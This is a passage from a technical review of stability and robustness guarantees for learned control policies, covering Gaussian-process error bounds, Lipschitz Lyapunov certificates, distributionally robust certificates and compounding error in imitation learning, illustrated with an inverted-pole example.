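All three policies stabilise the original pole, but if a change raises the coefficient to 2.4, only the policy trained with a discount factor of 0.5 lets the pole fall. When the discount factor is just above the threshold of 1/3, the discounted-optimal policy is stable at a coefficient of 2 but not at coefficients more than slightly higher.

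Removing the discount does not maximise robustness either. The policy u = −2x brings an undisturbed pole upright in one step, tolerates coefficients from 1 to 3, and keeps the tilt within w. A designer who wants this wider margin has to accept a cost 18% above the undiscounted optimum, because the policy pushes harder.

This also matters when a designer repairs an unstable policy. For linear systems, de Brusse and colleagues compute a stabilising policy as close as possible to a discounted-optimal policy that fails to stabilise the system. For the pole with a discount factor of 0.2, the optimum is u = −0.62x and the closest stabilising policies are just past u = −x, where even a tiny rise in the coefficient makes the pole unstable.

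The environment may also keep changing. With more than one state variable, a policy can be stable in each of two environments but unstable when they alternate. For example, suppose one environment sends (y, z) to (1.5z, 0.5y) and the other sends it to (0.5z, 1.5y). Either one alone shrinks every state to 0.75 of its size over two steps. When they alternate, (0, 1) goes to (1.5, 0) and then to (0, 2.25), and the state grows without limit. Checking each environment separately doesn't detect this instability. A single V that decreases in both environments rules it out, and the margin argument provides such a V as long as both errors stay within the margin.

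Slow drift uses up the margin gradually. If the pole's coefficient rises by 0.01 a month, u = −1.5x stops working after 50 months.

### Error bounds from data

So far we have assumed a bound on the model error. Gaussian-process regression is a common way to get one from data. At each state and action, it returns a prediction μ of the next state and a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. The user chooses in advance a kernel, a function that sets how closely the values at two inputs are related.

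Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used this to improve a policy while the system was running. They assume that for some number β, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖f(x, u) − μ(x, u)‖ ≤ β σ(x, u)

at all states and actions at once. The margin argument then applies with βσ as the error, so V falls wherever V(μ) + Lβσ < V(x). They check this on a grid, with an extra allowance for the states between grid points. The method also needs Lipschitz dynamics and a starting policy that already works near the equilibrium. It takes new measurements where it is most uncertain, but only where the system will stay in the certified region. As σ shrinks, more states pass the test and the region grows.

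The method was tested on a simulated pendulum with limited torque. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction, and the pendulum never fell.

However, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 in the experiment instead of using the theoretical value, because they considered the theoretical intervals too conservative. They note that the decrease condition then holds with high probability at each state, but not jointly across all states. A stability proof requires it to hold jointly, since a trajectory passes through many states and a single failure may invalidate the guarantee.

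Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined the same shortcut in algorithms that tune a controller by trying out parameter values. In their numerical experiments, fixing β at a constant produced intervals that missed the true function, even in fairly benign cases. Valid values of β exist, but they depend on an upper bound on the unknown function's norm, which measures how rough the function is relative to the kernel. They argue that engineers currently cannot derive this bound from what they usually know about a system, and they found that an invalid value led to significant safety violations.

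A review, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), calls this problem "largely unsolved", and *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) likewise lists a reliable bound that isn't overly cautious as an open problem. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) proposes estimating the norm from how the approximation error shrinks as samples accumulate. Some assumption will always be necessary, though, because an arbitrary function can do anything between the measured points. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) points out that estimating the worst-case model error from data is impossible in general.

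Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety on a Lipschitz constant for the unknown function and a bound on the measurement noise. The Lipschitz constant is still an assumption, but an engineer can often get one from physics or a detailed simulation, and other engineers can debate whether it is right.

A valid error bound can be too loose to be useful, because the error it assumes reduces the stability margin. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compares several bounds on a scalar system whose unknown part is exp(−x²) sin(10x). The controller that used a bound from 2013 had the lowest success rate.

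Another option is to assume the form of the dynamics. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, assume that the dynamics are an unknown matrix times a known list of functions of the state and action. If the data are noiseless and varied enough, they determine the matrix exactly. For the pole, two measurements would determine the coefficients of x and u. If the data contain errors, Hu and colleagues require V to fall for every matrix consistent with the data. The guarantee still applies if the list includes unneeded functions, but not if it omits one that the dynamics depend on.

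Some kinds of stability depend less on the model error. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) combines a Gaussian process with incremental input-to-state stability, which requires the distance between two trajectories of the same system to shrink to a level that depends only on the difference between their disturbances. For example, under a steady push of 0.1, the tilts of two poles that start differently converge, although both settle at 0.2. With high probability, the design achieves this stability inside a chosen safe set, without the residual offset of earlier learning-based designs. The property is useful when consistent behaviour matters more than reaching one particular state.

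### Robust certificates from Lipschitz networks

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) account for the disturbance during training. They train a policy and V together, both as neural networks with a preset Lipschitz constant. V must decrease at every state more than μ from the equilibrium, under every disturbance of size at most ε(x). The training condition takes the rate at which V changes in the model and adds ε(x) times the slope of V in the directions the disturbance can push. This is the same margin argument, but it uses the local slope of V instead of a single worst-case L.

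The dynamics f and the bound ε must be known in advance. The preset Lipschitz constant limits how sharply V can curve, which makes checking the inequalities over a whole region much faster. The system again converges to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, or to the equilibrium itself if there is no disturbance and μ = 0.

The method was tested on six simulated systems. The times are for checking the decrease condition on a GPU, with the smallest network for V.

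| System | State variables | Disturbance | Radius μ | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | turning rate off by 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 in one equation | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | friction coefficient of 0.001 | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | wind acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8 min |
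| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

For the pendulum, the certified region covered 72% of the state space under study, compared with 23% for a standard linear policy. For the pole on a cart, the figures were 5% and 0.2%. The certificates seem conservative near the equilibrium. In simulations starting from the edge of the certified region, the pendulum settled to within 0.05 of upright after about 10 seconds on average, well inside the radius of 0.3 within which V may rise.

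The disturbances Wei and colleagues chose for their tests are small. The pendulum's oscillating torque is about 1% of the largest torque that gravity exerts on it, and the quadrotor's wind is about 0.03% of gravity. The method may handle larger disturbances. Still, the arm's certificate covers only 0.025 newtons, while a different simulated robot stopped short of its basket under an unseen load of 35 newtons. On this evidence, such certificates suit friction and light wind better than a heavy hidden payload.

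### When the bound is older than the change

The most serious objection to these guarantees is that the error bound comes from data collected before the change. Suppose a thousand noiseless measurements put the pole's coefficient at exactly 2, so the error bound is correctly zero. If a payload later raises the coefficient to 2.6, the pole falls even though the recorded bound is still zero, and collecting more data before the change would not have prevented this.

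A Gaussian process gives some protection when the policy reaches states that are missing from the data, because σ is large there and the test fails, but it gives none when the dynamics change at familiar states, where σ stays small. Even at unfamiliar states, σ is only as reliable as the kernel. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on hilly ground with a gap in the height measurements. A model with the right periodic functions predicts the hills in the gap correctly. With the wrong functions or kernel settings, the predictions can be wrong and the uncertainty bands too narrow.

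Wei and colleagues accept the objection. They write that their method "does not certify stability for an unknown model", and that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the bound on the model error. If that bound holds with 95% probability, so does the guarantee.

One option is to base the bound on knowledge of what might change rather than on past data. An engineer may know the heaviest payload a robot will carry, or how much a joint weakens before someone replaces it. Wei and colleagues describe how to train and check V for a range of such parameters. If the dynamics depend linearly on them, it can be enough to check the corners of the range. For the pole under u = −1.5x and coefficients from 1.8 to 2.4, the two extremes give 0.3x and 0.9x, so |x| falls for every coefficient in the range. The guarantee then covers unobserved dynamics within the stated range. This approach suits machines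 because such ranges often exist for them.

Another reply is to keep measuring after deployment. *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns the disturbance while the system runs and derives a limit on the error of the estimate:

R/2 + (H + 2)q.

Here q is a limit on the state prediction error that holds at two consecutive times with a chosen probability, H is the Lipschitz constant of the learned estimate, and R limits how fast the estimation error can change. Even with perfect state predictions, the R/2 term remains. The method therefore makes an assumption about how fast the change happens instead of how large it is, and the limit q must still hold after the change.

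New data may also arrive too late. Suppose the pole's motor cannot push harder than 1 and the coefficient jumps to 2.6. A full push can save the pole only from tilts below 1/1.6 = 0.625. From a tilt of 0.5, the old policy takes the pole to 0.55. One exact measurement of that step gives the new coefficient, and a corrected policy brings the pole upright. From 0.6, the old policy takes the pole to 0.66, which is above the limit, so it falls even though the new coefficient is known.

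## What can be guaranteed when the environment is random and its distribution is uncertain?

Input-to-state stability gives no bound when disturbances have no maximum size, as with wind gusts that follow a normal distribution. A guarantee can then cover only averages or probabilities. Both depend on the distribution of the disturbances, which engineers must estimate from a limited sample and which may change afterwards.

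### A decrease on average

For random disturbances, Schoellig and colleagues ask only that V decrease on average, up to a constant:

E[V(x_{k+1}) | x_k] − V(x_k) ≤ −ℓ(x_k) + c.

The left-hand side is the average change in V over the possible disturbances at step k, given the current state. The function ℓ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, like a stage cost, and c is at least zero. The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero and finite variance.

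Adding up the inequality over the first N steps, and averaging over all disturbances, cancels every V except the first and last:

E[V(x_N)] − V(x_0) ≤ −[E ℓ(x_0) + … + E ℓ(x_{N−1})] + Nc.

V is never negative, so the average expected cost per step is at most c + V(x_0)/N. As N grows, the effect of the starting state disappears, so the long-run average cost is at most c.

For the pole, let x_next = 0.5x + w, where w has mean zero and variance s². With V = x², the expected next value is 0.25x² + s², so the condition holds with ℓ = 0.75x² and c = s². The long-run mean square of the tilt is therefore at most s²/0.75. The bound is exact in this example, so a noise variance of 1 gives a mean square of 1.33, and a variance of 2 gives 2.67.

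If the variance is infinite, the expected value of x² is infinite after a single step, and no c exists. A V that grows more slowly can still give a bound. Cauchy noise, for example, follows a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. With V = √|x|, the expected next value is at most 0.71√|x| + 1.41 for standard Cauchy noise, so the long-run average of √|x| is at most 4.8. (The true value is 2.)

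A bound on the average allows much larger tilts on individual steps. Under bell-curve noise of variance 1, the tilt exceeds 3 on about 1% of steps in the long run. If the motor cannot push harder than 1, a run of gusts will eventually push the pole too far to recover and it will fall, however small the variance, though this may take a very long time.

### The probability of converging

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) defines the region of attraction for a chosen probability p as the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium with probability at least p. The paper assumes that the noise model is known. It also assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, because the state would never settle if the noise had the same strength everywhere.

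Suppose V is expected to fall at every nonzero state where V < c. Then, for a trajectory that starts at x₀ in this region,

P(the state stays in the region and converges) ≥ 1 − V(x₀)/c.

This holds because V is at least c when the state leaves the region, while its expected value up to that moment cannot exceed V(x₀). The probability of leaving is therefore at most V(x₀)/c.

Suppose that gusts push the pole with a limited motor harder the further it leans, adding 0.5xz to its tilt x at each step, where z has mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of x² then falls at every nonzero tilt up to 0.88, so c = 0.78. The pole comes upright with probability at least 99% from a tilt of 0.1, 68% from 0.5 and 18% from 0.8. If the variance of the gusts doubles, the region shrinks to tilts below 0.77 and the guaranteed probability from 0.5 drops to 58%.

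Su and colleagues use a quadratic function near the equilibrium, derived from a linear approximation of the system, and a small neural network further out. The network is trained on an equation whose exact solution is below 1 at precisely the states with some chance of converging. The solver dReal then proves the required inequalities over whole regions. Multiplying the probability of reaching the inner region by the probability of converging from there gives a lower bound on the overall probability of converging.

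Su and colleagues tested this on a noisy Van der Pol oscillator, a standard example with two state variables. The region verified with the network was larger than those verified with a quadratic function or a polynomial method. Noise also allowed some trajectories to converge from points where the noise-free system would not. From one such point, more than 10% of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged. Su and colleagues name systems with many state variables as an open problem, because both the training data and the proofs require much more computation.

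### Stability of the distribution itself

Under constant noise a single pole never comes to rest, but the distribution of its tilt settles. Across many identical poles, each with its own gusts of variance 1, if the mean square tilt is m, it is next 0.25m + 1. Its distance from 1.33 therefore shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at every step.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* (October 2026) presents a framework in which the policy receives the current distribution of the state instead of a single state, and must make that distribution converge to a chosen target and stay there. A low or steady average cost does not ensure this. For example, if the cost is x² and each step sends x to −x, the average cost never changes, but a distribution centred on 1 moves to −1 and back indefinitely.

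Stability then requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of sand, and look for the cheapest way to reshape one pile into the other. Formally, a plan pairs each draw X from the distribution P with a draw Y from Q, and

W_p(P, Q) = the smallest value of (E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p) over all plans.

With p = 1, the work of moving sand is its mass times the distance moved. For two one-dimensional normal distributions, W₂² is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations.

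Although each state moves at random, the distribution moves deterministically once the action is fixed, so ordinary Lyapunov arguments apply to it. The framework describes the distribution by a short list of parameters ω, such as a mean and a standard deviation, with ω* for the target. For a learned policy, the Lyapunov inequality becomes

V(ω_{k+1}) − V(ω_k) ≤ −σ(‖ω_k − ω*‖) + Δ.

Here σ is the decrease that the learned model predicts, and the residual Δ combines the errors from learning and from estimating the current distribution. Like any constant error, Δ leaves a zone around the target where V may rise.

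The size of this zone can be computed in a scalar example:

s_next = a₁s + (1 − a₁)a₂ + noise.

The noise has standard deviation 0.5, and the policy chooses a₁ between 0.70 and 0.95 and a₂ between 0.5 and 1.5. The target is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, which stays unchanged only when a₁ ≈ 0.78 and a₂ = 1. Each step with that action reduces W₂² to at most 61% of its previous value. The table shows the results of learning the policy from recorded transitions of the distribution.

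| Recorded transitions | Radius of the uncertified zone | Distance at which the loop settled |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | no certificate | 0.032 |
| 200 | 1.3 | 0.0042 |
| 400 | 0.86 | 0.0010 |
| 800 | 0.52 | 0.0009 |

With the most data, the certificate leaves a zone more than 500 times wider than the distance at which the loop actually settled. Computing the error bounds also required the true model, which a real application would not have.

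A policy that takes only the distribution as input is also limited because it applies the same action to every copy of the system. For the pole x_next = 2x + u, a common push u shifts all the tilts by the same amount while their spread doubles at each step, so no such policy can keep the poles upright. The scalar example avoids this problem because part of the action sets the coefficient a₁.

The HalfCheetah experiment, which uses a simulated two-legged running robot, relaxes the restriction. The policy receives the robot's latest sensor readings and the mean and standard deviation of the last ten readings of speed and body angle. The target is an upright body and a speed spread evenly between 70% and 95% of a speed limit. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the long-run speed distribution and the target for versions of soft actor-critic that all had to respect the limit.

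| Policy input | What the critic learns | Target in the reward | Distance without sensor noise | Distance with sensor noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest readings | Expected return | No | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Latest readings | Distribution of returns | No | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Latest readings and recent distribution | Distribution of returns | No | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Latest readings and recent distribution | Expected return | Yes | 0.13 | 0.14 |

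The second and third rows differ only in the policy's input, so most of the improvement there comes from giving the policy the distribution. The last version has an advantage because its reward measures the distance to the target. With proximal policy optimization, another common algorithm, the full method came closest to the target without sensor noise, but not at a noise level of 0.2.

At a noise level of 0.5, above the training range of 0 to 0.3, the long-run speed distribution of the best soft actor-critic version was 0.65 away from its noise-free distribution, compared with 0.12 at a level of 0.2. No certificate limits this shift, because the Lyapunov guarantees were not established for any HalfCheetah policy.

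### Certificates for every nearby distribution

The bounds for the pole assume that the noise variance is known. If an engineer measures a variance of 1 and it later rises to 2, the true mean square becomes 2.67, which exceeds the bound of 1.33. A distributionally robust certificate allows for this by requiring the expected decrease to hold under every distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the sample, a set called the Wasserstein ball of radius r.

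Checking infinitely many distributions one by one is impossible, but a Lipschitz constant makes it unnecessary. Suppose that a function h of the disturbance has Lipschitz constant L. Moving a mass q of probability over a distance d changes the average of h by at most Lqd, and the total of all the products qd is at most r. So for every distribution P in the ball with p = 1 and a sample w₁, …, w_N,

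E_P[h(w)] ≤ (1/N)[h(w₁) + … + h(w_N)] + Lr.

Robustness therefore adds r times a Lipschitz constant to the bound. For the pole with V = |x|, the expected next value of V is at most 0.5|x| + E|w|, and |w| has Lipschitz constant 1. If the measured disturbances have an average size of 1 and r = 0.1, then c = 1.1, and the long-run average tilt is at most 2.2. The bound still holds if the distribution changes from step to step, provided that it stays in the ball whatever has happened before.

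The same ball gives no bound for V = x². Moving a small mass q over a distance r/q keeps the distribution within the ball, but can add about r²/q to the variance, an amount that grows without limit as q shrinks. With p = 2, distant moves count for more, and the root mean square of the disturbance can rise by at most r. If the disturbances still average zero, the mean square of the tilt is at most 1.33(s + r)². The ball must have a radius of at least 0.41 to cover a rise in variance from 1 to 2.

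### A learned robust certificate

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024) trained a policy and V together on this principle in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*. In this work, which predates their generalised Lyapunov functions, the unknown quantity ξ is an offset in, say, a robot's mass or friction. It is drawn once and then stays fixed, whereas a gust changes at every step. Their condition uses a probability instead of the expectation used in the pole example. For every distribution in the ball, V must fall at all states at once with probability at least 1 − ε.

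Let h(ξ) be the fastest rate at which V changes anywhere in the region when the offset is ξ, plus a small safety margin. If h(ξ) is negative, V falls everywhere. When ε is at most 1/N, the requirement follows from

(r/ε)L + max h(ξ_i) ≤ 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of h and the maximum is over the N samples.

With the penalty now divided by ε, the inequality ensures that V falls for every offset within r/ε of any sample. This distance is enough because a distribution in the ball can have at most a share ε of its mass further away. Moving more mass that far would exceed the ball's radius r. With few samples, the method amounts to a worst-case bound of radius r/ε around each sample.

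Long and colleagues tested it in two simulations, one of a pendulum and one of a car that has to climb out of a valley and stop at the top. The pendulum had a nominal mass of 1 kg. Training used five sampled offsets, in which the mass differed from nominal by −0.04 to 0.08 kg. The test pendulum was 0.1 kg heavier than nominal and had damping of 0.18 instead of 0.13. For the car, training used three samples of engine power, and the test reduced the power from 0.0015 to 0.0012. In both simulations, a policy trained on the average of the samples failed from all ten starting states, while the robust policy succeeded from all ten.

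These successes come from simulation, and the certificate does not explain them. For the pendulum, Long and colleagues chose r = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The test mass is at least 0.02 kg from every sample, so a distribution concentrated at that value lies outside the ball. The stronger inequality would cover every offset within 0.1 of a sample, probably including the test offset, but only if training had satisfied the inequality exactly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that exact satisfaction may not always be possible in practice and suggest checking the result with a verification program.

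For the car, no continuous policy can satisfy the inequality. At the test power, the engine can push with at most 0.0024, while gravity pulls with 0.0025 at the steepest points. A car at rest at the steepest point on the left therefore rolls right whatever the policy does, and one on the right rolls left. At some point between them, a car at rest stays at rest, so V cannot fall there. With r = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, the inequality would have to hold for power levels 0.001 below the samples, where the engine is even weaker.

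The same argument explains a failure that Long and colleagues report. When they cut the pendulum's torque limit from 15 to 9, below the 9.81 that gravity can exert, their method found no valid certificate, although a policy trained with proximal policy optimization could still swing the pendulum up. Their later multi-step condition allows V to rise during a swing, but it must also fail at the resting point.

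The inequality is also hard to satisfy near the equilibrium, because the penalty is the same at every state while V flattens. Long and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the equilibrium and prove convergence only to that ball. They also propose a looser version with a separate penalty at each state, but leave its stability analysis to future work.

### Choosing the radius

Statistics offers a starting point for r. If large values of ξ are rare enough, the true distribution lies within

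r = [log(c₁/δ)/(c₂N)]^(1/max(k,2))

of a large enough sample with probability at least 1 − δ, where k is the number of uncertain parameters. The system is then stable with probability at least (1 − ε)(1 − δ). Halving r takes four times as much data for one or two parameters and 64 times as much for six. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how quickly the tails of the distribution fall off, which a small sample reveals poorly.

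The pendulum experiment illustrates the difficulty. Five draws from a uniform distribution between −0.04 and 0.08 lie at an average Wasserstein distance of about 0.017 from that distribution. A radius of 0.01 is therefore usually too small to cover the sampling error in the mass alone, even without any distribution shift.

The formula doesn't account for later changes in the distribution either. If it may move by a distance s after the data were collected, the radius must be at least the statistical value plus s. Estimating s by comparing samples from past summers and winters assumes that future changes will resemble past ones. Conformal thresholds, which the next section introduces, also depend on how well past data represent the future.

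Making r very large can leave no policy that satisfies the resulting inequality. Suppose that the pole's coefficient is uncertain and that every sample equals 2. The policy u = −1.5x stabilises coefficients between 0.5 and 2.5, so it works only for r/ε below 0.5. With ε = 0.1, r must be below 0.05. The policy u = −2x raises this limit to 0.1, the highest possible for a policy proportional to the tilt.

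If the real shift exceeds r, the stated probability no longer applies, but some protection may remain. Suppose the inequality of Long and colleagues holds exactly and the true distribution is at distance r′ > r from the sample. Then at most a fraction εr′/r of its mass can be further than r/ε from the samples. With ε = 0.1, a shift of 2r raises the maximum probability of failure from 10% to 20%, and a shift of 10r leaves no guarantee.

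## What if the policy itself leads the system away from its training data?

A policy that imitates demonstrations makes small errors, and each one can push the system further from the training data, where the next error may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) calls this the compounding error problem, in which the error in deployment can exceed the error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows with the length of the task.

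### How errors compound

Suppose an expert holds the pole, x_next = 2x + u, exactly upright. The demonstrations then contain only the state x = 0 and the action u = 0. Two learned policies fit them equally well:

u = 0.01 − 0.9x and u = 0.01 − 1.1x.

Both are wrong by 0.01 at the only state in the data. In the closed loop they give x_next = 1.1x + 0.01 and x_next = 0.9x + 0.01. Starting from upright, the tilt after n steps is

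0.01 (1 + a + a² + … + a^(n−1)),

where the expansion factor a is 1.1 or 0.9.

| Steps | Tilt with factor 1.1 | Tilt with factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.065 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 11.6 | 0.099 |

With a factor of 1.1, the first error alone has grown 107-fold by step 50. With a factor of 0.9, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the tilt never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

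The general property behind the bounded sum is incremental stability, which means that nearby trajectories converge. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong, exponential form of it. For any two trajectories x and x′ with inputs u and u′,

‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + C [‖u_t − u′_t‖ + ρ‖u_{t−1} − u′_{t−1}‖ + … + ρ^(t−1)‖u₁ − u′₁‖],

with C at least 1 and ρ below 1. For a closed loop, the inputs are whatever someone adds to the policy's own actions. If both trajectories start at the same state and their inputs never differ by more than ε, the distance between them is at most Cε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cε/(1 − ρ), however long the task lasts.

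It matters whose closed loop has this property. Suppose the expert's does, with u = −1.5x and ρ = 0.5. If we treat the learned policy as the expert plus an error, the bound is twice the largest error at the states the learned policy visits. But the demonstrations do not cover those states. For u = 0.01 − 0.9x, the error is 0.01 + 0.6x, so the bound on the tilt is larger than the tilt itself and does not limit it.

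If the loop under the learned policy is incrementally stable, we can instead treat the expert as the learned policy plus an error. Then only errors at the expert's states matter, and we can measure those on the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost in deployment is then at most (2 + L)C/(1 − ρ) times the total error on the expert's states, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy. But checking that the learned loop is stable requires some knowledge of the dynamics.

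### Stable systems with unstable imitators

A stable system and a stabilising expert do not guarantee a stable imitator. For example, the systems x_next = 0.5x + u and x_next = 0.5x − u differ only in the sign of the control input, and both return to x = 0 without control. An expert using u = −0.8x in the first system, or u = 0.8x in the second, gets x_next = −0.3x. Swapping the two policies gives x_next = 1.3x in both systems, which is unstable. If the demonstrations stay at x = 0, an imitator cannot tell from them which system produced them.

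In this example the learner could do nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues build a family of systems with more state variables, in which doing nothing would imitate the expert poorly. They prove that for any learner that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, some system in the family makes the deployment error at least proportional to 1.05^H ε, up to a ceiling. H is the number of steps, and ε is the error on the demonstrations that a good learner can achieve. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 after 50 steps and 132 after 100. The result covers any such learner that learns only from the demonstrations, even if it knows the reward. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often real robot tasks behave this way.

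Language models and game-playing systems face a milder problem because their actions are discrete. A learner can match a discrete action exactly most of the time, and earlier theory then bounds the error by a polynomial in H. With continuous actions, the learner may come very close to the expert's action but almost never matches it exactly.

One remedy is to spread out the demonstrations. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's data cover a neighbourhood of the path densely enough, ordinary imitation has limited compounding error, even for systems that are unstable without control. For the pole, a single demonstration of u = −0.15 at x = 0.1 would expose an error of 0.07 in the policy u = 0.01 − 0.9x, seven times its error at upright.

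Another remedy is action chunking, in which the policy executes several actions before observing the state again. In a simulation of a deliberately hard stable system, ordinary imitation drifted far off course. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Random actions and no action started with larger errors, but these errors did not accumulate, and both ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines chunking and wider data collection as remedies, since changing the learning procedure alone does not remove the exponential growth in error. Chunking relies on the system's own stability to damp errors between observations. The pole has no such stability,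 so an error would double at each step of a chunk.

### Lyapunov density models

Another option is to accept an imperfect policy and keep the system in regions covered by the training data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the density P(x, u) of that data, which is high for familiar pairs of state x and action u. Allowing only actions with P(x, u) ≥ c is not enough, because an allowed action can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar.

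Their remedy is a function G that looks ahead:

G(x, u) = max { −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }.

The first term is large when data are sparse at the system's current point. The second measures how sparse the data are at the sparsest point the system will meet later if it takes the best possible actions. If we start from G = −log P and apply the formula repeatedly, G converges to −log of the lowest density along the best available path.

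If G(x, u) ≤ −log c, then some sequence of later actions keeps the density at or above c forever. By the formula, some next action u′ gives a G no higher than the current value, so choosing it at every step keeps G at or below −log c. Since G is never less than −log P, the density stays at or above c. The sublevel set of G is therefore forward invariant under those actions. Unlike a strictly decreasing Lyapunov function, G may stay constant, so convergence is not guaranteed and the system may keep moving among familiar states.

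A small version of an example by Kang and colleagues shows how this differs from the obvious rule. The state is a whole number that starts at 0, and the action is added to it. Recorded players either walked left to −3 and stayed there, or walked right to 3 and then made one random move. Each of the six walking moves makes up 1/8 of the data, as does staying at −3. The last 1/8 is split evenly among 100 different moves at 3, so each has a density of 1/800.

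Suppose moving right earns a reward and a planner looks three steps ahead with c = 1/8. It finds three allowed moves to the right and takes the first. From then on the data contain no way back, and the planner arrives at 3, where no move has a density above 1/800. G is log 800 for the first move right and log 8 for the first move left, so limiting G to log 8 permits only the move left. A longer planning horizon doesn't solve the problem, because a similar dataset exists for every horizon.

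The guarantee assumes deterministic, fixed dynamics f and exact P and G. In practice, neural networks estimate both P and G. Kang and colleagues also multiply the second term by a discount factor γ, which helps their analysis of errors but weakens the guarantee over time because the lower bound on log P is multiplied by γ^(−t). With γ = 0.99, a guaranteed density of 1/8 falls to about 1/290 after 100 steps, even without estimation errors. They show that γ = 1 is possible for some systems, such as stable ones. They also note that a familiar state does not guarantee an accurate model.

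In simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose, a planner with a learned model earned more reward when constrained by G than when constrained by density alone, by disagreement between several models, or not at all. Each constraint used its best threshold. The threshold matters a great deal. The hopper fell over with a loose one, hopped to its target with a moderate one, and stood still with a strict one, which is very familiar behaviour but does not complete the task.

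### From density to uncertainty

*In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023) pursued the same aim with a filter that corrects any policy's actions to keep the system among familiar states. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that judging familiarity by the predicted state can fail, because a wrong prediction can look familiar. Their robots plan with a world model, a learned simulator that compresses camera images and predicts what follows. When they used one to predict a car entering an obstacle absent from its data, the predicted car jumped to a safe place.

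Seo and colleagues instead train several predictors and measure how much their predictions of an action's result differ. If the difference would exceed a threshold now or later, a fallback policy takes over. In one simulated task, a robot arm must pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives the results from 1,000 starting conditions.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Out of time |
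|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and low data density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter in the last row overrode 38% of the actions, and one run in five still failed. The filter also reduced collapses when the researchers replayed 50 recorded failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga. Seo and colleagues offer no guarantee for the system as a whole, and they assume no unknown disturbances.

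*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) adapts a trained policy at deployment without changing its parameters. The policy is a transformer that also predicts future states, so it can predict several trajectories from the starting state. The method compares these trajectories by their least familiar step and keeps the one where that step is most familiar. The policy then predicts continuations from a segment of that trajectory, and the method selects the one that meets a Lyapunov condition at the most steps. A segment of this last trajectory becomes a prompt that steers the policy's real actions.

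On twelve simulated navigation tasks, adding this step to a policy trained with safety costs lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.90 times the permitted level, with almost the same reward. The cost rose in three tasks, and in three it remained above the limit. Han and colleagues say the method worked without cost labels because the demonstrators mostly avoided hazards, so familiar states were usually safe. If the demonstrators had driven through hazards, those states would have been familiar too. The theorem bounds the probability that the imagined trajectory leaves the certified set, so it applies to the real trajectory only to the extent that the learned model is accurate.

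### Separate bounds for the policy and the dynamics

None of these methods allows for a policy that errs in a system that has also changed. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, bound the effects of the two separately. They want to limit the distance between the real trajectory under the learned policy and the expert's trajectory in a model fitted to the demonstrations. Between these two they insert a third trajectory, that of the learned policy in the model. By the triangle inequality, the total gap is at most the sum of

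- the policy gap, between the learned policy and the expert, both in the model; and
- the uncertainty gap, between the real system and the model, both under the learned policy.

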